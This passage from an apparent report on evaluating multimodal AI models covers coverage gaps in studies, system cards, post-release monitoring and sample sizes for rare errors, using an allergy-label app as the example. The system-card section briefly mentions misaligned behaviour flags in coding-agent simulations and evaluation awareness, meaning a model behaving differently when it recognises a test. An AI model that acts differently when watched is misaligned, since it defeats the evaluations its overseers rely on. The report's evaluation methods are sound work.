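| Safety | 2 (5.9%) |

Only five studies checked whether the model relied on the image. The counts in the table add up to 46, so at least 22 of the 34 studies tested a single property. Those studies can't show whether models that generalise better are also more honest or better calibrated, since that requires measuring several properties of the same model. Testing across the whole field is probably even less complete, because the review included only studies that tested at least one of the eight properties. Sadanandan and colleagues propose an eight-item checklist to make testing more complete.

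### What system cards show and outsiders can't check

In the vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports how often the model responds safely to prohibited requests that combine text and images. Those results don't show how well the model reads a label. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, gives no accuracy figures for images or audio.

OpenAI does use realistic traffic in other tests. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is closer to deployment than an ordinary benchmark, but results from coding work inside OpenAI are a poor guide to how a model handles blurred photographs. OpenAI also runs tests on difficult conversations modelled on real ones. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and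 it runs these tests without the deployed model's safeguards. It also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

Outsiders can test accuracy. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many image problems that had defeated the previous year's models, but were still poor at geometric reasoning. But outsiders can't see how often uploads fail, what kinds of photographs people send, which version answered a particular request, or what the provider's own monitoring has found. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* points out that the models underlying AI scribes are also proprietary, so evaluators have to judge them by their output.

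### Monitoring after release

The company that runs an app can see much more of this, but there is little evidence about the best way to monitor. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose team at Mayo Clinic has put 17 algorithms into radiology practice, note in *State of the AI* that few reports describe practical experience. Still, the failures above suggest a workable procedure.

The allergy app should log whether each photograph or recording arrived, its size before and after resizing, the model version and settings, and the answer. It needn't keep every photograph, and it should ask permission to keep any. In the diary study, 16.5% of entries contained sensitive content, such as medical or financial details.

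Reviewers then label a random sample of real requests, ideally before seeing the model's answers. They need to check the kind of answer where the worst error could go unnoticed. For chest X-rays that software reports without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists also report a random selection of those the software called normal. Reports of harm are insufficient, according to the paper, because people seldom report faults in medical devices. For the allergy app, reviewers would sample the answers that say an allergen is absent.

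The company can also send photographs with known answers through the live app, including failed uploads and packets whose ingredients are out of frame. This tests the whole path from the phone to the answer. Regular checks may also reveal an update that the provider didn't announce. The company should exclude these tests from its statistics about users.

Evaluators need to break error rates down by modality and user group, then weight them by actual use. Suppose reviewers check answers for 300 photographs and 300 typed labels, and find errors in 6% of the photograph answers and 1% of the label answers. If photographs make up 90% of requests, the overall error rate is 5.5%, whereas pooling the two samples would give 3.5%.

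After each update, the evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the evaluator has to use its saved answers instead. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and keeping a plan for returning to the earlier version.

Signals that are easier to collect can help between reviews, but they are ambiguous. The Davis team suggests tracking how many notes physicians leave unedited. If that number rises, the scribe may have improved or physicians may have stopped reading carefully, and reviewers can only tell which by checking a fresh sample of notes.

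### How many cases to check for a rare error

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen answers that say an allergen is absent and find none wrong. By the earlier formula for a test with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. A model that was wrong in 1% of such answers would still show no errors in this check about one time in 20, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If the app gives 50,000 of these answers a month, a 1% error rate means 500 false assurances a month. One error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

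Sampling from all answers would be less informative. If only one answer in five denies an allergen, a random 300 would include about 60 denials, and if none of those was wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be 4.9%. The same problem affects small groups of users. If 30 of the 300 denials went to blind users and none was wrong, the error rate for those users could still be about 9.5%. To lower that limit to 1%, reviewers would have to check about 300 denials given to blind users.
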